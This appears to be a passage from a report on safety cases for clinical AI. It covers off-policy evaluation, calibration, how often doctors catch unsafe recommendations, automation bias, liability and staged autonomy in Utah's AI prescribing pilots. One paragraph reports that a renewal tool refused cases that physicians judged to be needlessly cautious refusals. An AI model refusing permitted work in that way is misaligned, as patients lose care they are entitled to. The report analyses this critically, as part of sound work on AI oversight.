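*ABC'S of AI* discusses a 2025 study of this kind, OVISS, in which a model chose when to start vasopressin, another vasopressor, in more than 14,000 patients with septic shock. The study projected that following the model would have cut the odds of death by 19%. For such a result, the article gives an example E-value of 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor could account for the whole benefit if it were linked to both vasopressin use and death by risk ratios of at least 1.46. A doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks could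 plausibly be linked to both that strongly.

The way developers prepare the records also matters. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined the common practice of dividing irregular records into equal blocks of time. In real insulin records, this often reversed the apparent order of cause and effect. When a high glucose reading and the insulin dose the doctor gave in response fell in the same block, the dose could appear to come first. This happened to more than 70% of such pairs.

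The researchers then trained models on data from 30 virtual patients with diabetes and tested them in the simulator, where they could see the true results. Every model trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician that had generated the data. Off-policy evaluation on data grouped into blocks predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved. It was fairly accurate on the original, irregular data.

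The simulator was much simpler than a patient with sepsis, so these figures may not apply to the AI Clinician. But the AI Clinician also learned from four-hour blocks, and its high estimated value came from off-policy evaluation. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* cites a 2019 reanalysis that found the AI Clinician's apparent advantage over doctors was partly an artefact of the evaluation procedure.

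Off-policy evaluation is useful for rejecting poor models and choosing which one to test next. It cannot support the main claim at level 2 or above, for three reasons. It estimates average reward, while the safety case depends on the rate of unsafe outcomes. It is least reliable where the tool departs most from doctors' habits, and at higher levels nobody corrects those departures before they take effect. The effective sample can also be too small. With an effective sample of three patients and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%.

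Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of this type of reinforcement learning, published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 relied entirely on past records, and only three had tested their models in a prospective human trial. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation and silent trials as preparation for a randomised trial, which could show whether patients do better when the model is used.

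### Knowing when to hand over

A level 3 tool can decide when to call for help by using an uncertainty estimate, a number that expresses how likely the tool's output is to be wrong in a particular case. The estimate can be high because similar patients respond differently to the same dose, or because the model was trained on few similar patients. A call for help is most useful in the second situation, where a doctor may have knowledge that the model lacks. The developers of the sepsis tool could count how often doctors tried the proposed dose in similar patients, and make the tool call for help when the count is too low.

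Testers usually check first whether the estimates are calibrated. If a tool is 95% confident in each of 1,000 predictions, about 950 should be correct. The expected calibration error, which *NUP-REPORT 1.0* includes among its measures, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of predictions in group *k* and *N* is the total. Like any average, the calibration error can hide dangerously poor calibration for some patients. Suppose the tool is right for 912 of 950 ordinary patients and 30 of 50 patients with heart failure, always with 95% confidence. The calibration error is only 0.8 percentage points, although the tool is right for 60% of the patients with heart failure.

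Calibration is also hard to define for dosing decisions with no correct answer. The developers can instead have the tool predict something that staff will soon observe, such as blood pressure 20 minutes later, and call a doctor if the actual pressure is well outside the predicted range.

The safety case needs a direct measurement of the share of its unsafe choices that the tool recognises. The level 3 argument for Northgate required at least half, which testers could support with 95% confidence if the tool recognised five out of five unsafe choices. To show with the same confidence that it recognises at least 95%, they would need it to recognise 59 out of 59. The rarer unsafe choices are, the more episodes testers need to find them. If the tool makes one unsafe choice in 500 episodes, finding five will take about 2,500 episodes and finding 59 will take about 29,500.

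Testers can collect this evidence faster by creating difficult cases, for example by deleting readings, delaying them or adding patients from outside the operating scope. These tests are necessary, but they cover only the problems that the testers thought of. The team must also report how often the tool calls for help unnecessarily, because a tool that called a doctor for every patient would flag all its errors without reducing the doctor's work.

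### What changes for language models

A language model writes free text, can answer questions far outside its intended use, and may answer the same question differently when asked again. A single acceptable answer to each test question is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, gave 54 difficult emergency cases to six general-purpose models, three times each. Two emergency doctors scored the 972 answers and classified 44 as dangerous, meaning potentially fatal, contraindicated or grossly inadequate. The dangerous answers came from 34 combinations of model and case. In 31 of those combinations, the doctors classified only one or two of the three answers as dangerous.

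Average scores did not reliably identify the riskier models. GPT-5.1's average score was in the middle group, but it gave the most dangerous answers, 12 out of 162. The study's method still applies, although its rates are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

For a safety case, testers should put each clinical case to the model many times and count it as a failure if any answer is dangerous. If a model answers a case dangerously one time in three, three attempts will miss the danger 30% of the time, while ten will miss it about 2% of the time. Repeating a case does not add independent cases, so the 972 answers cover only 54 patients. Even if none of those answers were dangerous, they could support only a claim that the model fails in fewer than about one case in 18.

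The reference answer also depends more on human judgement than it does for a scan. The two doctors' scores agreed only moderately, so a team should have several clinicians score the answers independently and examine every disagreement about whether an answer is dangerous. The team should also vary the wording of each question, because clinicians will phrase the same question differently and the model's advice may change with the phrasing.

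## Testing whether clinicians catch the tool's errors

At levels 1 and 2, the safety case depends on clinicians stopping the tool's errors. Northgate's level 1 case, for example, includes the claim that doctors reject at least 90% of unsafe recommendations. To support such a claim, a hospital must measure the catch rate, which is the share of unsafe recommendations that clinicians stop before the patient comes to harm.

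### A simulated ward round

The most relevant measurement comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), a study by the researchers behind the AI Clinician. They put 38 intensive-care doctors through a simulated ward round. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a working monitor and a paper chart, while a researcher played the bedside nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, then saw a recommendation and could revise the doses. The researchers then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

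The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each doctor received four safe and two unsafe ones, for a total of 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. "Unsafe" meant an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

| Doctor's response | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 83% (95% interval 75% to 91%) | 29% (21% to 37%) |
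| Wanted a senior or second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |
| Would stop it or wanted that opinion | 92% (86% to 98%) | Not reported |

The study's abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who only asked for help. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior colleague would probably have stopped the advice. That may be true at Northgate, but Fell Valley's night doctor may have nobody to ask. A hospital should use 83%, which excludes the doctors who only asked for help, unless it can show that a senior doctor answers in time and decides correctly.

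Junior doctors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations than senior doctors (79% versus 83%), a difference that could be due to chance. They asked for a second opinion far more often (70% of the time versus 28%). The site module therefore needs evidence that doctors can reach a colleague, especially where junior doctors work nights.

Colleagues can also weaken the check. In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to talk the doctor into accepting the advice. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in.

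Several features of the study probably raised the catch rate. The bad doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them the tool had worked on past records but nobody had tested it prospectively. A third of the advice was unsafe, so doctors had reason to stay alert. They had also committed to their own dose before seeing the tool's, and then had to answer a direct question about stopping it, which nobody asks on a real ward.

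The study supports a level 1 claim for doctors who work in this order and face gross errors. It provides little evidence for level 2, because each doctor made one decision per patient and never had to watch a tool for hours.

### Explanations and attention

Manufacturers often offer explanations as a safeguard, on the theory that a doctor who can see the tool's reasons will notice when they are bad. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tested this with the 19 doctors from the simulation whose eye-tracking glasses worked. Each recommendation appeared beside four explanations, including the inputs that mattered most and the predicted effect on mortality.

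Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot), compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Doctors fixated on the explanations 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. In the full report of the simulation, Festor and colleagues add that doctors looked back at the monitor or the chart no more often after unsafe advice.

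The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings did not match how much they had looked at the explanations. With only 19 doctors, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Even so, a manufacturer who claims that explanations help doctors catch errors should support the claim with data on doctors' decisions, because a satisfaction survey could lead to a very different conclusion.

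### Studies in which people followed wrong advice

Other experiments have found much lower catch rates. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this and similar studies and concludes that over-reliance can impair performance, but that single studies or studies with limited designs cannot establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

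Experience may protect some readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). When the software marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and stayed at 63% among the most experienced. But each group contributed only 30 readings with the software and 30 without, and even experts followed many wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment. A hospital should therefore not assume that experience will protect its consultants.

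In the largest of these studies, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient (Morey, Rayo and Woods, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, 2025). They worked without AI, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. The researchers report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

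The score measured how well participants separated emergencies from other patients. A fall of 100% means they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger fall means they worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies. Many of the misleading predictions concerned cases that nurses without AI had found easy. The notes did not help, even when they contradicted the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the solid red bar showing the prediction overwhelmed the notes. Most participants were undergraduates, so the effect may differ in size among experienced intensive-care staff.

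Training does not reliably solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. After adjustment, those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the doctors given correct advice. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger. Part of the gap comes from losing the help of correct advice, and the trial does not show how the doctors would have done without AI.

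Warnings may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases, again with three wrong answers. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

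The doctors in the sepsis simulation may have done so well because they had to choose a dose before seeing any advice. None of these experiments isolates that cause, because they also differed in their tasks, their participants and how obvious the errors were. The range of results is still a strong reason for a hospital not to use the 83% figure as its own estimate.

### What a catch rate is worth

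Suppose that 2% of a tool's recommendations are unsafe, an assumed figure, and that doctors catch 83% of them:

0.02 × (1 − 0.83) = 0.0034

About 0.34% of recommendations are then unsafe and get through. If the hospital removes the doctor, the tool itself must be unsafe no more than 0.34% of the time to keep the same residual risk, so it has to be about six times better. In general, it must improve by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the catch rate:

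| Catch rate | Unsafe advice that gets through | Improvement needed to remove the doctor | Independent cases needed, with no failures, to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%: bottom of the interval for stopping | 0.50% | 4 times | 600 |
| 83%: doctors who would stop the advice | 0.34% | 6 times | 880 |
| 92%: including requests for help | 0.16% | 12 times | 1,900 |

If clinicians are good at catching the tool's errors, moving to level 3 or 4 is therefore harder to justify. At level 3, the tool can make up for some of the lost protection by alerting a clinician.

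While a doctor still checks the tool's choices, a cautious team would use the lower end of the interval for the catch rate. Northgate's limit of one unsafe choice in 100 low-pressure episodes assumes that doctors catch 90% of them. At a catch rate of 83% the limit tightens to about one in 170, and at 75% to one in 250. Doctors who did as well as those in the simulation would not meet Northgate's present claim.

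The safety case also has to report the rate of false rejections beside the catch rate, because a doctor who rejected every recommendation would have a perfect catch rate. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 20 would be unsafe, and doctors would stop about 17 of them. If they also stopped 29% of the 980 safe ones, they would reject 284, or about 17 safe recommendations for every unsafe one they stopped. These false rejections would not necessarily harm patients, because the doctor's own dose may be just as good, but they would remove much of the reason for having the tool.

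### When the tool and the doctor fail on the same patients

The calculation works only if *c* is the share that doctors catch of the errors the tool really makes. Experimenters usually plant errors, often in patients for whom the mistake is plain. A tool's own errors may cluster in patients who are difficult for doctors too. In this invented example, the tool still gives unsafe advice 2% of the time:

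| Patients | Share of recommendations | Unsafe advice in this group | Catch rate | Unsafe advice that gets through, as a share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1% | 95% | 0.05% |
| Difficult | 10% | 11% | 40% | 0.66% |
| All | 100% | 2% | 65% | 0.71% |

If testers planted nearly four-fifths of their errors in ordinary patients, they would measure a catch rate of 83% and expect uncaught errors in 0.34% of cases, half the true rate.

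Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out this problem for software that helps readers find breast cancer. Let *e* be the tool's rate of unsafe advice for a given kind of patient and *m* the rate at which doctors miss it. Then:

share that gets through = average *e* × average *m* + cov(*e*, *m*)

The covariance is positive when both rates are high for the same patients. In the table, doctors' average miss rate over all patients is 10.5%, so multiplying the averages gives 0.21%, and the covariance adds the other 0.50%.

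It also affects which improvements to the tool are worth making. In an example from Strigini and colleagues, readers using the software miss 18.9% of cancers. Making the software ten times better on easy cases, which are 90% of the total, lowers that only to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowers it to 17.1%.

Recent studies suggest that AI systems and doctors often get the same cases wrong. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) gave 150 invented primary-care cases to five AI systems and eight doctors, with one or two doctors on each case. All five systems chose the wrong main diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every doctor who saw the case was wrong too. The doctors were wrong 43% of the time, so only two or three such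 cases would be expected if their errors were unrelated to the systems' errors. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes one of the systems, but this finding does not make their product look better.

The five systems were also all wrong together in one of every 19 cases, whereas independent systems with the same individual error rates would all be wrong in about one in 1,000. This weakens the argument for traffic lights based on other language models, which may show green for the errors that doctors need help with.

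*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) distinguished over-reliance on the AI from errors doctors would have made anyway. Thirteen family doctors held 260 simulated consultations on deliberately hard cases. The AI produced suggestions every time, but the doctors could see them in only some of the consultations. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestions and 38.8% of the time if they could not. The difference could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the figures mean that about 70% of the matching errors would have happened without the AI's influence, so training doctors to resist automation bias would not have prevented them.

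The AI Clinician learned from doctors' decisions, so it may share their errors. If it has learned their habit of leaving some very low blood pressures untreated, many doctors will probably see nothing wrong with its advice. A fixed rule outside the model is a better safeguard here than a doctor's review, because it does not depend on doctors' habits.

### Designing a test for one's own tool

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital start by auditing its own cases. Clinicians record their decisions without the tool, the frozen tool runs on the same information, and reviewers count the cases in which both were wrong. In their worked example, clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the tool in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the audit both are wrong in 1.5%. Clinicians are therefore wrong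 in 20% of the cases where the tool is wrong, about twice their usual rate.

Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected by chance. This rule is hard to use because, by their own calculation, a clinician and tool with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The ratio also matters less to patients than the number of dangerous errors that get through. The audit is most useful for finding patients on whom both the clinician and the tool fail. It works only where reviewers can agree on a right answer, which for sepsis doses restricts it to clear extremes.

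The hospital then has to test clinicians while they use the tool. For the sepsis tool at level 1, the test could run as follows:

1. Collect unsafe recommendations that the tool made in its silent trial, and add planted ones where there are too few. Include moderate errors as well as extreme ones, in the same mix of patients as on the ward.
2. Recruit the doctors who will use the tool, including junior doctors and those who work nights. Use the real screen, with the usual number of patients and interruptions.
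3. Have each doctor choose a dose before seeing the tool's, if that is how the ward will work. If the ward will show the advice first, the test must do so too.
4. Give some doctors the same patients without the tool. The comparison shows which errors the tool causes and which the doctors would have made anyway.
5. Define a safe range for each patient in advance, and count a miss whenever the final dose falls outside it.
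6. Report the results separately for each kind of patient and error, along with the share of safe advice that doctors rejected.

The scoring needs care. In a breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counted automation bias when a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. With doses, a doctor can move halfway towards a dangerous recommendation without matching it. Festor and colleagues therefore also measured influence on a scale:

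influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

An influence score of zero means the doctor ignored the advice, and a score of one means the doctor adopted it completely. A doctor who starts at 0.2 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, sees a recommendation of 0.8 and settles on 0.5 has an influence score of 0.5. The final dose may be harmful even though the doctor did not accept the recommended one.

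Averages can hide harm in this kind of test. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms with and without computer support, to estimate how the support changed their decisions. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people with good, mediocre and poor output from the tool, and examining the results for each separately.

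To support a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, doctors must catch 29 out of 29 unsafe recommendations, 45 out of 46, or 59 out of 61. Ideally, each answer should come from a different doctor, because one doctor's answers tend to resemble each other. If a unit has only 12 doctors and each is tested once, then even if they all catch the error, the result supports a catch rate of at least 78% with the same confidence. Small hospitals will have to pool their tests or set a stricter limit for the tool.

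Testing doctors with errors as rare as they are in practice takes a lot of their time. If 2% of recommendations are unsafe, showing doctors 29 unsafe ones takes about 1,450 recommendations. The simulated patients in the sepsis study took over five minutes each, so this would take about 130 hours. A hospital could run most of the test with more frequent errors, then test a smaller group at the realistic rate to see how much less often they catch errors. It should never plant unsafe doses among recommendations for real patients.

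A level 2 test has to include long periods in which nothing goes wrong. The testers then introduce an unsafe change without warning and time how long the doctor takes to notice it and take control.

### Who answers for the errors that get through

Some of the tool's unsafe advice will reach patients in orders that a doctor has signed. Lawton, Morgan, Habli, Porter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that signing can shift legal blame to the doctor without making the patient any safer. Lawton, who leads clinical AI at a Bradford hospital trust, lists being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest.

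A doctor can accept the tool's recommendation or replace it, but may not know, for instance, that a diabetes tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups. The advice may already have shaped the doctor's own judgement, too. Yet under NHS guidance, a professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable.

The law then makes the doctor the easiest person to sue. According to Lawton and colleagues, a patient in England and Wales who sues the manufacturer has to prove a defect in an opaque product, and software supplied on its own may not count as a product. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. The hospital usually pays, but only after the doctor is found to be at fault, and the manufacturer's contract may prevent either of them from recovering the money.

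Habli and colleagues make a related moral argument. Philosophers commonly hold people responsible for an action only if they controlled it and understood it well enough. A doctor meets both conditions for the final choice, but has no control over how the AI Clinician reached its recommendation and little understanding of it.

Many doctors and lawyers take the opposite view, that whoever makes the final decision should answer for it. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said of a doctor who trusts a machine and loses a patient to suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* assigns liability to the developer when a tool works independently and to the clinician when it is assistive, because clinicians can make their own assessment. Habli and colleagues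 themselves accept that accountability discourages complacency and supports patients' trust.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that blame matters even if the hospital pays, because a lawsuit still harms the doctor personally and professionally, and manufacturers who never pay have little incentive to make their tools safer than they need to be to sell.

Holding doctors responsible is justified where they can check the advice, and the catch-rate test measures whether they can. If nearly every doctor in the test rejects a certain error, it is reasonable to expect the same on the ward. If half of them miss it, blaming the one who was on duty is unfair and will not protect the next patient. The manufacturer and the hospital knew about that weakness, or should have, and the safety case should make them responsible for controlling it.

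Accountability might also make doctors check more carefully, but *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, found no study that had evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error. A safety case therefore cannot claim that a doctor's signature raises the catch rate unless tests show that it does.

Lawton and colleagues would rather redesign the tool so that it predicts the effects of each treatment and leaves the choice to the doctor and patient. For sepsis, the screen might show the expected blood pressure after each of several doses. Doctors would have more control over the decision, and it would be fairer to hold them responsible for it. The hospital would still have to test how doctors respond when the predictions are wrong, because the AI that misled the Ohio State nurses also gave only predictions.

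## Widening and withdrawing autonomy in stages

Tests on old records and simulated patients can show that a tool is ready to advise doctors, but not how it will perform over months of real treatment. A hospital can collect evidence of that performance in stages, widening the tool's autonomy when the results justify it and withdrawing it when they don't.

### Five stages

| Stage | What happens to each output | Evidence that opens the next stage | Finding that sends the tool back |
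|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Clinicians do not see it | Live data arrive complete and on time, and unsafe outputs stay below the stated limit in every patient group | Missing data or too many unsafe outputs: back to the developers |
| Advice | A clinician sees it and decides independently | Clinicians catch the stated share of unsafe outputs in tests, and patients do no worse than before | Clinicians accept outputs too quickly to have checked them: back to silent running |
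| Action with prior approval | The tool prepares an order, and a clinician approves it before it takes effect | The tool's orders, before any correction, meet the stricter limit for acting without approval | A clinician approves an unsafe order: back to advice |
| Action with later review | The order takes effect, and a clinician reviews it within a set time | Reviews of every case confirm the limit, and the tool calls for help when it should | A serious preventable harm, or a backlog of reviews: back to prior approval |
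| Sampled review | A clinician reviews a random sample, every call for help and every side effect | None, because this is the last stage | Too many errors in the sample, or an untested change: back to review of every case |

During silent running, the hospital is still at level 0. The advice and prior approval stages are both level 1, provided clinicians really check each output. In later stages, the level depends on whether anyone would step in before an error caused harm.

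Records from the prior-approval stage can hide the tool's errors. If physicians correct four of 100 orders and the hospital keeps only the final versions, those four errors won't appear in its records. The hospital has to save each order as the tool wrote it, because physicians will no longer make those corrections at the next stage.

Later review protects a patient only if it happens before an error can do harm. A day's delay in review is usually acceptable for an acne cream, but not for noradrenaline. The sepsis tool's next stage after prior approval would therefore be level 2, where a doctor watches it continuously. Northgate has nobody to do that, so its tool would have to stay at prior approval.

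Increasing a system's autonomy should require evidence of safety, but a reasonable suspicion of a problem should be enough to reduce it. Aviation authorities do something similar when they shorten an airline's permitted diversion times after a rise in engine failures.

A hospital also needs enough staff to return a tool to a lower level of autonomy. Suppose a tool issues 200 prescriptions a week and physicians review only a sample, but a problem then means that two physicians must go back to approving every prescription. At five minutes per approval, this would take about 33 physician-hours a week. A service that no longer employs those physicians would have to close or keep using a tool it no longer trusts.

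### Utah's acne-prescribing pilot

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. Since October 2026, it has let software from Nolla Health, a New York company, prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. The patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the software can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and cannot treat severe acne.

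The pilot skips the advice stage and starts with prior approval. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a regular sample.

Accounts of the review schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, describes two physicians approving each of the first prescriptions, reviews at least weekly in the second stage, and a 10% sample each month in the third. Physicians will also review every case with a side effect or a call for help.

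If reviewers find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three (three divided by the number of cases). After 500 cases without errors, it could be as high as 0.6%. The second figure is valid only if the same version of the software handled all 500 cases and reviewers judged its original choices, not the corrected ones. If the company updates the software after the 100th case, only the 400 later cases count, and the upper limit rises to 0.75%.

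To move up a stage, according to a company blog post that ABC News quotes, the tool must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Fixed conditions like these are much better than a general promise to expand carefully, but two of them are weak evidence of safety:

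- **Agreement.** If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the tool passes, although the true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. Agreement also measures the wrong thing. Two physicians may choose different creams that are equally safe, or both accept one that the patient should not use. A count of unsafe prescriptions would be more useful.
- **Serious adverse events.** Creams rarely cause them. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a serious reaction even to a well-chosen cream. The chance of seeing none in 500 patients is then about 95%. If bad prescribing doubled the risk, the chance would still be 90%, so a clean record would hardly distinguish a good tool from a bad one.

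These weak numbers are tolerable mainly because the tool can do little harm. If 3% of prescriptions were wrong, 30 patients in 1,000 might have sore skin or a cream that does not work. Most would notice and could stop using the cream. The short list also works like a fixed rule outside the model, because no software error can produce a prescription for a drug that is not on it. For noradrenaline, a 3% error rate would be 30 times Northgate's limit of one untreated episode in 1,000.

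Some errors are harder for patients to notice. A patient may not know that doctors usually avoid some acne creams in pregnancy, or that a rash is not acne. In the third stage, the tool is at level 3 for irritation that sends the patient to a physician in time, but at level 4 for errors that nobody notices, unless the case is in the sample.

The company cannot expand the list by itself, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to the services in the company's proposal and requires all parties to sign any change. The agreement also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. That liability gives the company a reason to find errors that the agreement's safety conditions would miss.

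### What a sample can detect

If a proportion *p* of prescriptions is wrong and a physician reviews *m* of them, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. Suppose, for illustration, that the physician reviews 20 cases a week:

| True error rate | At least one error in a week's 20 cases | At least two errors in four weeks' 80 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4% | 1% |
| 1% | 18% | 19% |
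| 5% | 64% | 91% |

A week in which the reviewer finds no errors is therefore weak evidence. With a 1% error rate, it would take 15 weeks of sampling to have a 95% chance of finding even one error. If the 20 cases are a tenth of all prescriptions, about 30 patients would have received a wrong prescription by then. These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer misses half, the chance of finding an error in a given week falls from 18% to about 10%.

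The last column shows how a trigger might work. A rule that returned the service to full review after two errors in four weeks would probably catch a 5% error rate within a month and would rarely trigger at a 0.2% rate. A single serious error should still be enough to return the service to full review.

A fixed percentage is a poor way to set the sample size. If the app issues 50 prescriptions in a month, a 10% sample contains five. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, that sample has about a 5% chance of including an error. Small services should review a minimum number of cases, or all of them.

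### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

In January 2026, before the acne pilot, Utah made an agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software covers 191 common drugs but cannot renew controlled substances or change a patient's treatment.

The pilot began by requiring a physician's approval before each renewal was issued. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician has to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software can renew drugs in that class without review. Finding no errors in 250 cases would still be consistent with a true error rate of 1.2%. Counting each class separately prevents hundreds of easy renewals of one kind of drug from hiding a problem with another.

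Accounts of the second phase differ widely on how much review it will include. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that clinicians will review prescriptions soon after the software issues them, and that random sampling will come later. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in this phase.

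Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the renewals the first had questioned. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate.

The 97% figure is too high to use in a safety case. The second review could only raise agreement, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician approved. At 91%, Doctronic would fail Nolla's 95% test, although the companies may count agreement differently. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review.

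The software declined to renew the other 28%, and physicians thought 31% of those refusals were too cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. If the system approved all of that 31%, about one in nine of its renewals would be of a kind it used to pass to a physician. Earlier reviews would provide little evidence of how safely it handles these cases, so the count of 250 should restart for them.

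The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in an April letter, saying it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which asked for an immediate suspension. State officials refused, saying the pilot was already safe because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That reply is reasonable only if the physicians catch the errors, and agreement rates don't measure whether they do.

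After about three months, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated every disagreement between software and physician as "minor-to-moderate" risk or lower. The state still had no robust evidence that patients benefited, because it had postponed most measurements of benefit to later phases. A safety case needs this evidence earlier, since even a small risk is hard to justify without a benefit.

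The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on agreement rates and on any harm the company learns of. It lets the state end the pilot at any time, for any reason. Officials may hesitate to use such a drastic power when the evidence is uncertain. An automatic return to prior approval for one drug class would be easier to apply.

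### An eye-screening system that began by working alone

IDx-DR, the screening system for diabetic eye disease, was granted autonomy in one step rather than in stages. In a trial that Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, its developers tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary-care sites. The system detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

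A trial could justify this because the developers could compare each result with an independent expert reading of detailed images of the same eye. The system still missed about one in eight patients who needed a specialist. This risk is acceptable mainly because the disease usually progresses slowly and patients return for screening each year.

Clinics that adopt the system still need specialists to review a sample of its cases, mainly people it told to come back in a year, because no specialist would otherwise see them. Staff should also track how many photographs the system rejects. A sudden rise could reveal a dirty lens or poor lighting before anyone misses a diagnosis.

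### Keeping the case true after release

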